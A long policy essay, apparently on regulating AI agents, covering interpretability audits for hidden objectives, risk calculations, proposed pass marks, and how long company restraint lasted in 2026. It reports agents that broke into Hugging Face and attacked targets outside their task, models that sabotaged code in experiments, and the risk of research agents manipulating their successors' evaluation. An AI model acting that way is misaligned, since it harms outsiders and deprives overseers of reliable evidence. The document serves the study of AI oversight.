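The developer never trains the model on these features, so training gives the model no reason to suppress them.

Anthropic thought none of its sketches fully succeeded. A feature for harmful plans might become active when the model writes about Voldemort, and the feature that matters might be missing from the set. The model's representations might also change over a long context, which is a particular problem for agents that run for hours. Anthropic also could not say what counts as winning the game in the last step. A blue team might lose one round, improve its methods and win all the others.

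Later research has weakened the first two steps by showing that sparse autoencoder features are worse detectors than ordinary probes. The third step has held up better. Anthropic did something similar when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested. The sketch allows developers to use probes instead of features, so the structure of its argument could still be used without sparse autoencoders.

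### What current frameworks ask for

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, suggested that developers of more dangerous models might have to use interpretability to show that catastrophic behaviour is unlikely. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is less demanding. Once AI systems can automate research, the company plans to run assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", but the policy sets no pass mark. It also recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their systems won't commit sabotage. It suggests evidence such as monitoring and signs that the model has no tendency to deceive, but does not specifically mention interpretability.

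Anthropic's safety roadmap is slightly more concrete. The company aimed to have assessments that use interpretability findings by October 2026, and to check its methods on intentionally misaligned models. That check is close to an auditing game, but again has no pass mark.

The wording of these documents matters beyond one company. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, which have also served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

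Companies have begun to write real safety cases. Anthropic released a pilot in 2025, the first complete case of its kind that it knew of. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine representative pathways to catastrophe. Anthropic released a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, in which it used interpretability as one of several kinds of evidence and called that work exploratory.

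One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. The company cites its experience with earlier models and with deliberately harmful training, how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that the company raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low".

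Terms like "very unlikely" are hard to use in a decision about permission. If "very unlikely" means 1%, a regulator could accept five times as much potential harm as if it means 5%. A rule should therefore require a number, even a rough one, and the evidence behind it.

### The permission calculation

Let *p* be the remaining chance that the agent has a dangerous hidden objective after it has passed its tests. Let *H* be the expected harm if it has one, and *G* the gain from permitting the agent now instead of waiting. The regulator should permit the agent if

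*p* × *H* < *G*

In the earlier example, a cleared model still had a 2.8% chance of a hidden objective. Permission isn't justified if the expected harm, should the model have one, is more than about 35 times the gain (1/0.028). If an agent would bring $2 billion in benefits during the wait, the regulator could accept an expected harm of up to about $70 billion in that case.

Not every hidden objective leads to disaster, so it helps to divide *H* into two parts. In a separate sketch about controlling a model that may be malign, Anthropic writes the risk as the chance of misalignment multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if the model is misaligned. With *c* for the chance that the agent gets past every safeguard and *D* for the damage it then does, the condition becomes

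*p* × *c* × *D* < *G*

If monitoring stops 90% of attempts, *c* is 0.1 and the acceptable damage rises from 35 to about 350 times the gain. A developer can therefore get permission by containing its agent better as well as by understanding it better.

The calculation also depends on how much waiting would reduce the risk. If a better test would reduce the remaining chance from *p* to *p*′, waiting avoids an expected harm of (*p* − *p*′) × *H*. If the chance fell from 2.8% to 1%, the wait would be justified only if the harm exceeded about 55 times the gain, rather than 35. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, which would make *p*′ very small. If research stalled and *p*′ stayed equal to *p*, a temporary delay would only postpone the risk, and the choice would be between permitting the agent and banning it.

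The formula covers only one kind of failure, hidden objectives. The regulator should add a similar term for recklessness of the kind behind the 2026 break-ins. The gain in the formula must also be the public's gain, because a company receives much of the profit from an early release but outsiders may bear most of the harm.

Under its policy, Anthropic similarly weighs risks against benefits, and the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision. When the risk from the whole industry is high, the company may also argue that its own models add little to it, though its board and its oversight trust must then approve the report. A regulator shouldn't accept this argument from individual companies, because each could make it by pointing to the others.

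For some agents, the worst outcome is so bad that no sensible figure for *D* exists. The result then depends almost entirely on guesses, and a very small *p* is falsely reassuring because nobody can measure it. Auditors would have to find about 350,000 planted objectives without a miss to bring *p* down from 10% to one in a million through audits alone.

The US government could also use such estimates when it buys AI systems. FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that agencies treat a poor understanding of a system's internals as part of its cost. Unlike a pass mark, this would reward developers for partial progress. But the memo acknowledges that ranking systems this way is currently difficult.

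### Combining test results

Two tests that each miss 25% of hidden objectives would together miss only 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, if their mistakes were independent. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

and the last term can be much larger than B's usual miss rate.

Suppose that 10% of hidden objectives are invisible to both tests, perhaps because they leave no readable trace until a particular trigger appears. For the other 90%, the tests miss independently. To have an overall miss rate of 25%, each test must miss one-sixth of these visible objectives, since 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/6 = 0.25. The chance that both tests miss is then

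0.10 + 0.90 × (1/6)² = 12.5%

which is twice the figure from simple multiplication. Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps. Multiplying the miss rates of five such tests gives about 0.1%, but the true figure can never fall below 10%.

The difference affects the decision. The table below assumes that 10% of models have a hidden objective and that each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models.

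| Relation between the two tests | Both miss | Remaining chance after two passes | Permission fails once harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their mistakes are independent | 6.25% | 0.8% | 131 times the gain |
| 10% of objectives are invisible to both | 12.5% | 1.5% | 66 times the gain |
| They always agree | 25% | 2.8% | 35 times the gain |

Two tests can share blind spots. For example, the teams that run them may rely on the same set of features or have practised on the same planted objectives. A model that recognises one test will probably recognise the other too.

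An assessor can measure the overlap by running both tests on the same planted models. If test A misses 10 of 40 models and test B catches 5 of those 10, the joint miss rate is 5/40, or 12.5%. The developer should get credit only for this measured rate, with a margin for the small sample. This measurement won't reveal blind spots that no planted model exposes.

Some results can't be multiplied at all. For example, a recovery score for a circuit explanation can support a safety case, but it can't be used as a detection rate. Each extra test also blocks more harmless agents. If two independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, nearly 10% of harmless agents would fail at least one.

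### A proposed table of pass marks

The table below is a proposal, not an existing standard. It groups agents by what they could damage. All percentages should hold with 95% confidence, and auditors may wrongly flag no more than 5% of harmless models.

| Agent | Possible damage | Evidence required | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confined coding:** no network access, and a person reviews the code before anyone uses it elsewhere | Lost work or faulty code | Test of the confinement | An adversary finds no way out in 300 attempts |
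| **Supervised computer use:** a person approves payments, messages, deletions and new logins | Leaked data or wasted money | Test of the person and the monitor together; a published audit with no pass mark | They stop at least 90% of planted harmful actions |
| **Unsupervised work on open networks** | Break-ins and other harm to outsiders, often permanent | Auditing test, forecasts and monitoring | Auditors find 34 of 34 planted objectives; forecasts are within about 10 percentage points; the monitor stops at least 90% of planted harmful actions |
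| **Research on new AI models** without approval of each experiment | Flawed or sabotaged successors, possibly beyond repair | All three tests of understanding, and monitoring | Auditors find 349 of 349 planted objectives; forecasts from internals beat those from past behaviour by two standard errors; an adversary finds no error in the circuit explanations in 300 attempts; the monitor stops at least 99% of planted harmful actions |

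For confined coding, the regulator mainly needs to know that the confinement is real, which it wasn't in the 2026 break-ins. The assessor should therefore check the connection from outside instead of relying on the developer's description.

Reviewing the code also matters, because code can do damage after it leaves the isolated machine. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code in experimental scenarios. If nobody reviews the code before it controls a power station, the agent doesn't belong in this category.

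Supervised computer use has no pass mark for understanding because a person can refuse the most damaging actions. But people may approve requests without reading them, so the assessor should plant harmful actions in realistic work and count how many get past both the user and the monitor. If the starting chance that the agent has a hidden objective is 10%, and the chance that a harmful action gets through is also 10%, the combined risk is 1%. That risk would be acceptable if the damage were no more than 100 times the gain. The published audit would give regulators a record of how well auditing works before they rely on it for more dangerous agents.

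For unsupervised work, auditors who find all 34 planted objectives probably miss fewer than about 8.5% of hidden objectives. That leaves about a 1% chance that the model has one. If the monitor stops 90% of harmful actions, the combined risk is about 0.1%, which would justify accepting possible damage of up to 1,000 times the gain. If half of all models had a hidden objective before the audit, the same results would justify accepting damage of only about 120 times the gain. The audit and monitor figures can be multiplied only if the monitor also works on the objectives that auditors tend to miss.

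The forecasts are needed because an audit for hidden objectives might have cleared the models behind the break-ins. The developer would predict how often its agent exceeds its permitted scope in situations chosen by an adversary. It could base these forecasts on past behaviour alone, since they are meant to catch surprises. A high predicted rate of violations should count against permission even if the prediction is accurate.

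The marks are highest for AI research because an agent could damage both its successors and the evidence about them. Anthropic warns in its policy that such systems could manipulate how developers train later models and assess their safety. This is already a practical concern because Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, according to a company estimate that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The proposed marks would leave a combined risk of about one in 100,000 if the starting chance is 10% and the misses don't overlap.

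For research agents, the regulator should also insist on an explanation from the model's internals. A research agent may help produce the behavioural evidence used to judge it, so past behaviour alone is a weak basis for trust. A recovery score can hide a rare but dangerous circuit, so an adversary would instead look for cases where the model does something the explanation rules out.

Auditors could do the testing during a compulsory wait. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses new models to develop more powerful ones, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. At the pace of the UK sandbagging game, auditing 349 planted models and 59 harmless ones would take about 13,000 person-hours. That would require about 26 full-time auditors over 90 days, or more than 160 over 14 days.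 Creating 349 different objectives would probably take longer than auditing them.

If the blue team misses an objective, it should report the failure and start again with new objectives. This would settle how to treat a team that loses one round and wins the rest, which Anthropic left open. Without a restart, the team could learn the red team's habits and improve its score without getting better at finding unfamiliar objectives.

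The categories depend on what an agent can access because capability is getting harder to judge. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Within each category, the marks should still become stricter as models become more capable, as Hubinger proposed, because a more capable agent can do more damage with the same access.

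Amodei's November proposal is similar in structure to the table. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his call to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". His proposal would govern the training and deployment of models, whereas the table governs what an agent may do with an existing model.

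### How much understanding to demand

Some people would accept nothing less than full understanding. In 2025 Amodei described the field's goal as something like a precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, though he didn't make it a condition for releasing agents. A complete explanation could expose failures nobody had thought to test for, and it might also give assurance about events too rare to measure.

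ARC has fully explained only tiny networks, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that superhuman systems might think in concepts that humans can't grasp. If so, requiring full understanding would amount to a permanent ban. If legislators want to ban the most dangerous agents, they should do so openly, so that nobody mistakes the ban for a test developers can prepare for.

Carlsmith's own approach supports accepting partial understanding together with behavioural tests and monitoring. He calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers must train and test an AI in safe situations, then rely on it where a single failure could be catastrophic. He thinks systematic behavioural experiments can achieve a lot, because researchers can run them far faster and more cheaply on AI than on people. Tools that reveal a model's reasoning would help rule out the possibility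 that it is faking good behaviour.

He also points out that an AI only has to behave safely in the dangerous situations it will meet, not in every imaginable one. This is a good reason to limit what an agent can reach, because each limit reduces the number of situations the safety case must cover. The marks should also rise with capability, because a more capable AI has dangerous options in more situations, which leaves fewer where researchers can test it safely.

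Requiring only partial understanding means relying on several imperfect checks, which can look stronger together than they are if they share blind spots. This approach still seems best for unsupervised agents, which can do serious but limited damage. It is harder to defend for agents that do AI research, because a mistake could affect every later model. The regulator should refuse permission for these agents whenever it can't put a believable upper limit on the damage.

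The case for dropping the understanding requirement is strong where people can easily undo the damage an agent does. Developers can learn from mistakes there, and delaying the agents would hurt users more than it would protect them. The main danger is that small harms add up. If 10 million agents each cause $100 of damage that their users could have reversed but didn't notice, the total is $1 billion. The regulator should assess the damage from all copies of an agent together, and should check how quickly people discover and repair its mistakes.

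A developer could also move its agent into a category with lower pass marks by requiring users to approve the agent's actions. This incentive is useful only if the approvals stay in place. Experienced users already tend to grant agents more autonomy, and if most of them switch the approvals off, the regulator should apply the pass marks for unsupervised work.

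## How long restraint could last

Pass marks for agents matter only if somebody is still holding agents back when researchers are ready to try to meet the marks. Restraint can end because a leading company resumes what it had stopped, a rival outside the arrangement catches up, or a government orders companies to go faster. Researchers run out of time whenever a company resumes, but the restraint has worked if the company first met the condition it set, and failed if it did not.

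### What companies held back in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026, after 29 months. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The promise had included an exception from the start. GovAI points to a footnote, broadened in the policy's second version, that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

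The mood changed in July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures that day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, but did not ask anyone to do so yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also accepted that no company could reasonably slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma.

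OpenAI did briefly slow down alone. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its coming Astra model had "Critical" hacking ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns. In September, OpenAI reportedly cancelled GPT-6.1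 Astra, although cancelling one version does not prevent a company from releasing the next.

Anthropic delayed both a release and a training run in the same year. In a reply to a critic, reprinted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says the company had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay and that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

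| What the company held back | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos-class models | About four months | Stronger safeguards against hacking |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given in August | More evidence of alignment |
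| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Release cancelled | None |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with a January start |

Every delay of known length lasted between two weeks and about four months. The evidence covers only a few cases at a few companies, and the companies chose what to disclose.

### Amodei's case for a slower pace

Amodei has become the most prominent advocate of slowing down AI development. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) gives two reasons for doing so. AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in the Hugging Face break-in a group of agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

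He also says that a slowdown made little sense to him in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents. Studying them to learn about dangerous agents would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give researchers plenty to study. This is a good argument for delaying the next generation, but it is also an argument against withholding all agents, because researchers need agents to experiment on. A rule could exempt such experiments in confined settings.

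Amodei's plan has three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, common standards and limits on development speed for companies in democratic countries, and negotiations with authoritarian governments. In his November essay, he adds principles for legislation but still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he thinks companies can build it safely.

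Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never says whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. This matters for an understanding requirement because a developer who rejects even a universal pause is unlikely to wait indefinitely for researchers to pass a test. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the researcher Geoffrey Irving denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that if continuing is dangerous enough, stopping is in a company's own interest even when nobody follows, and it makes stopping easier for others. The companies' behaviour suggests that they do not yet think the danger is that great.

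### What governments did

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within a day. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes his reason, "Whoever wins AI, wins", and says he called the companies' concerns "a hoax". Refusing to slow the industry down is different from ordering it to speed up. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, told companies worried about their unreleased models, "I support your decision to be responsible". A company may therefore delay its own model without defying the White House. Acting together is harder. Amodei thinks some forms of coordination raise legal problems that only the government can remove.

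On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that nobody can enforce the accord in court. The accord contains no limit on training, no delay and no test of understanding. However, the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

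Congress has been slow. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer, but by 17 September none had reached the floor of the House, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Three bipartisan proposals give an idea of what might pass:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.
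- The FRONTIER Act deals with transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Its sponsors first wanted it to block new state rules on these subjects, but one of them proposed in November that stricter state laws should survive.
- Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of a broader safety bill on 19 November, announced in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

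The Kill Switch Act could apply to agents already in use, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. Under such a law, the government could not block an agent merely because nobody understood it.

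Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. But some Republicans already support slowing AI development, and 64% of Americans said in a September AP-NORC poll that it was moving too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Without Trump's consent, a binding delay may have to wait until his term ends in January 2029.

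Chinese state media treated Amodei's proposal as an attack. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that the Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", partly because Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China. China Daily accused the American companies of trying to hold back Chinese AI. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily also argued for cooperation where neither country can manage the consequences alone. Neither government has offered to slow down, though Amodei's November essay mentions one small result, White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

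### When a rival catches up

Suppose a leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its rival's speed. The gap shrinks by 1 − *s* months every month, so the rival catches up after

*L* / (1 − *s*) months

Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months, and says the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. The table uses three months for the gap between US companies.

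| Rival | If the leader stops | If the leader goes at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading US company | 3 months | 6 months |
| The leading Chinese companies | 6–12 months | 12–24 months |

On these figures, Anthropic's six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead. The lead also lasts twice as long if a company slows down instead of stopping, which partly explains why companies prefer to talk about pacing.

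The calculation assumes that the rival's speed stays the same. If Chinese companies partly depend on copying American models, as Amodei alleges, they would slow down once they had nothing new to copy. The greater risk is that the rival speeds up. Samuel Hammond, quoted in Mowshowitz's post, expects fully automated AI research to raise capability as much in a day as it used to rise in three to six months. A rival that automated first could close a twelve-month gap within days. A slowdown that does not restrict automated research may therefore be much shorter than the table suggests.

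An agreement among companies also lasts only until the first one leaves. The accord has five signatories that develop frontier models. If each had an independent 5% chance of resuming in any month, the chance that all five were still holding back after *t* months would be

0.95⁵ᵗ

which falls below half in under three months. If evaluators or penalties reduced each company's monthly chance to 1%, the agreement would have an even chance of lasting almost 14 months. In practice the chances aren't independent, since one popular new product would tempt all the others at once.

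### Little restraint on the use of agents

In 2026, companies held back almost nothing except training and new releases. OpenAI came closest to restricting agents just after the Hugging Face break-in, when it stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly". Forlini reports that work on customer products continued through the August pause.

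Basu (2026) points out in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI introduced a range of more independent agents on the day of the White House accord. Weekly users of OpenAI's coding and office agents also more than tripled between July and the end of September, during the most public debate so far about slowing AI.

Investors expect this growth to continue. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, while Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion. Customers can also leave, and Tom's Hardware reports that many users have moved to cheaper models such as the Chinese Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If only one company withdrew its agents, it would lose much of its business, and its customers would probably switch to a competitor's agents.

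Narrow restrictions have lasted much longer. Anthropic has kept its filters against biological weapons since May 2025, or about 19 months, even though they also block legitimate biologists and competitors advertise looser ones. Most customers never encounter these filters, so they cost far less than withdrawing a product. By the same reasoning, developers are more likely to accept a rule against only unsupervised agents on open networks, or against agents that do AI research, than a rule against all agents. Research agents are a partial exception, because companies want to use them internally.

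A law on use would have one advantage over a law on training, because it could apply to foreign products. An American limit on training does not restrict a Chinese developer, but a ban on selling unapproved agents in the United States could keep that developer's agents off the American market even if it caught up with American companies. The restraint would therefore not automatically end when a rival caught up, though some users would get around the ban by running models themselves, and American companies would complain about losing customers abroad.

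### Whether a stated end point helps

Supporters of an understanding requirement can argue that people will accept a delay more readily if they know what would end it. A company gives up less by agreeing to wait for a particular result than by agreeing to wait indefinitely, and investors can plan around that result. Opponents also find it harder to call the delay a disguised ban.

The history of Anthropic's policy is the best available test of whether clear conditions last longer. The company defined its third level of safeguards in detail, put them in place in May 2025 and has kept them. It left the higher levels largely undefined, intending to specify them later, and dropped the pause commitment before it reached them. This fits the claim, but the third level was also much cheaper and easier to reach, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of clarity and difficulty.

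Anthropic's explanation suggests that both mattered. The company had expected its capability thresholds to be clear, but nobody could say whether its models had crossed them. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, yet passing did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Some of the safeguards also looked unattainable. The research organisation RAND had described a level of security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

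Support for restraint falls as people learn that the condition for ending it looks unreachable. If researchers have a 10% chance of meeting the condition each month, the chance that they do so within a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If the monthly chance is 1%, the chance within a year is about 11%. A company might agree to wait because it believes the monthly chance is 10%, then withdraw after a year of results more consistent with 1%.

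A vague end point, by contrast, lets a company declare its condition met whenever it likes, and outsiders have no way to show that it is wrong. OpenAI put its largest run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", but almost any new experiment provides some. Pachocki's unspecified milestone has the same weakness. Anthropic's January date is easy to check, but the run could start on schedule even if the safeguards were disappointing.

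GovAI describes another problem, which applies even to a precise condition. If crossing a capability threshold triggers an expensive pause, a company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed the threshold. Similarly, if passing a test ends the pause, the company has a reason to declare that it has passed. A clear condition is much more useful if someone else decides whether the company has met it.

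The claim seems right for conditions that are specific, within reach and judged by an outsider. For a distant goal, the rising pass marks for different kinds of agent could serve as intermediate steps, which should help because each advance in understanding would bring a reward. The rule should also set a date for reviewing progress. For most agents, the delay could end on that date unless the regulator renews it, so that the public doesn't wait endlessly for a useful product. For research agents, the delay should continue by default, since otherwise a company could wait for it to run out.

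### Estimates

These ranges are judgements based on the short record of 2026 and the catching-up calculation. Each range is measured from the day that kind of restraint begins.

| Kind of restraint | Likely duration | Most likely end |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays training | Two weeks to 3 months | It meets its own standard, or a US rival draws level |
| One company holds back a release | 1–6 months | Its safeguards are ready, or a rival releases something similar |
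| Leading US companies slow training together without a law | 3–12 months | One of them leaves |
| A US law stops frontier training | 6–12 months | Chinese companies catch up |
| A US law halves the pace of training | 1–2 years | Chinese companies catch up |
| The US and China slow down together, with inspections | 2 years or more | One side withdraws or cheats |
| One company withdraws agents already in wide use | Days to a few weeks | Customers leave |
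| Companies voluntarily withhold a new kind of agent | 2–6 months | A competitor launches one |
| A US law withholds a new kind of agent | 1–3 years | Congress gives in to commercial pressure |

The longer kinds of restraint may also take years to begin. Only companies' own delays are in force now, and a US law in early 2027 would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override a veto. A joint slowdown with China has no close precedent in AI. Scientific American reports that in June Anthropic pointed to arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. The main such treaty, signed in 1987, provided for inspections and lasted until 2019, but missiles are much easier to count than training runs.

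A serious accident could lengthen most of these periods. The Hugging Face break-in did little economic damage, but within a month after OpenAI disclosed it, the company had announced its first safety pause and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had asked for a way to slow down. An attack that shut down hospitals or banks might persuade enough Republicans to override a veto. But it could also lead a government to order faster work on defensive AI, which would end the restraint.

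## Whether any test could be met in time

A law that withheld a new kind of agent might last one to three years, and companies acting voluntarily would probably withhold it for only a few months. Researchers would have to reach the pass marks within that time. Their record with earlier targets gives some idea of how likely they are to succeed.

### Targets and changes of direction

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He said he would bet strongly on having the MRI for AI he hoped for within 5–10 years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he worried that interpretability would come too late.

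"By 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year. Anthropic will almost certainly miss the earlier date. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate activations into text are more promising, and Anthropic has begun to base some of its production monitors on them. However, the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which suggests that they can't yet reliably detect most problems.

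Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed direction a year earlier. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems, using measurable tasks to test whether a method helps. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team spent the first half of 2024 improving the scores of sparse autoencoders and learned little from it. The team learned more from practical tasks, which confirmed that simple probes were better detectors and showed that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. Nanda also notes that a simple subtraction of activations was enough to suppress test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the long effort towards near-complete understanding had been basically useless.

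In a companion post, a Google DeepMind team describes interpretability as good at producing insights but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore prefers to gather evidence about single incidents. For example, if a model puts a security flaw into important monitoring code, researchers might find out whether it was scheming or confused. This is probably a sensible use of their time, but it is less useful to a regulator, who has to rule out bad intentions in general rather than prove them in one case.

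Lindsey's team made a similar choice. Over the past year it has moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as explaining incidents and catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in writing. Two of the best-equipped teams in the field have now stopped treating full explanation as their main goal, which makes it less likely that a circuit test could be met in time and somewhat more likely that an auditing test could.

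### A surprise about neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, reported a result that points the other way. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz quotes his estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Researchers had long believed that a typical neuron in a language model responds to many unrelated concepts.

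Cammarata thinks a neuron usually starts with one concept and adds related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to both "pr" and random-looking strings from web addresses, until Cammarata decoded the strings and found words with "pr" in them.

The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises further evidence from Goodfire, which found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.0, that is an increase of about 0.06, far smaller than the gap of 0.8 in the earlier example of a 90% recovery score. But measuring how few neurons matter at any moment does not explain what they do together.

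A developer who could label nearly every neuron would still have to explain how the neurons combine over the thousands of steps an agent takes. In a model with a million neuron poles, leaving 2–4% unexplained would mean 20,000 to 40,000 unexplained poles, which could easily include a rare and dangerous circuit.

Some people at OpenAI called the work historic, while several interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine. Mowshowitz warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% reported earlier. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, writes in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that the field is still "very far from being solved", though Cammarata may have made it more tractable. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the result holds for their closed models. That could change, because OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, according to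 The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts an earlier period of excitement, in 2023, when researchers hoped that features would make models readable. By 2024–25, different teams were producing different maps of the same model, and a feature that supposedly meant "God" could respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Cammarata's result deserves some weight, but other groups should repeat it before anyone changes a forecast much.

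### What other forecasters expect

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning a correct explanation of its internal decision-making that people can understand. Katja Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that only 20% of respondents thought this was more likely than not.

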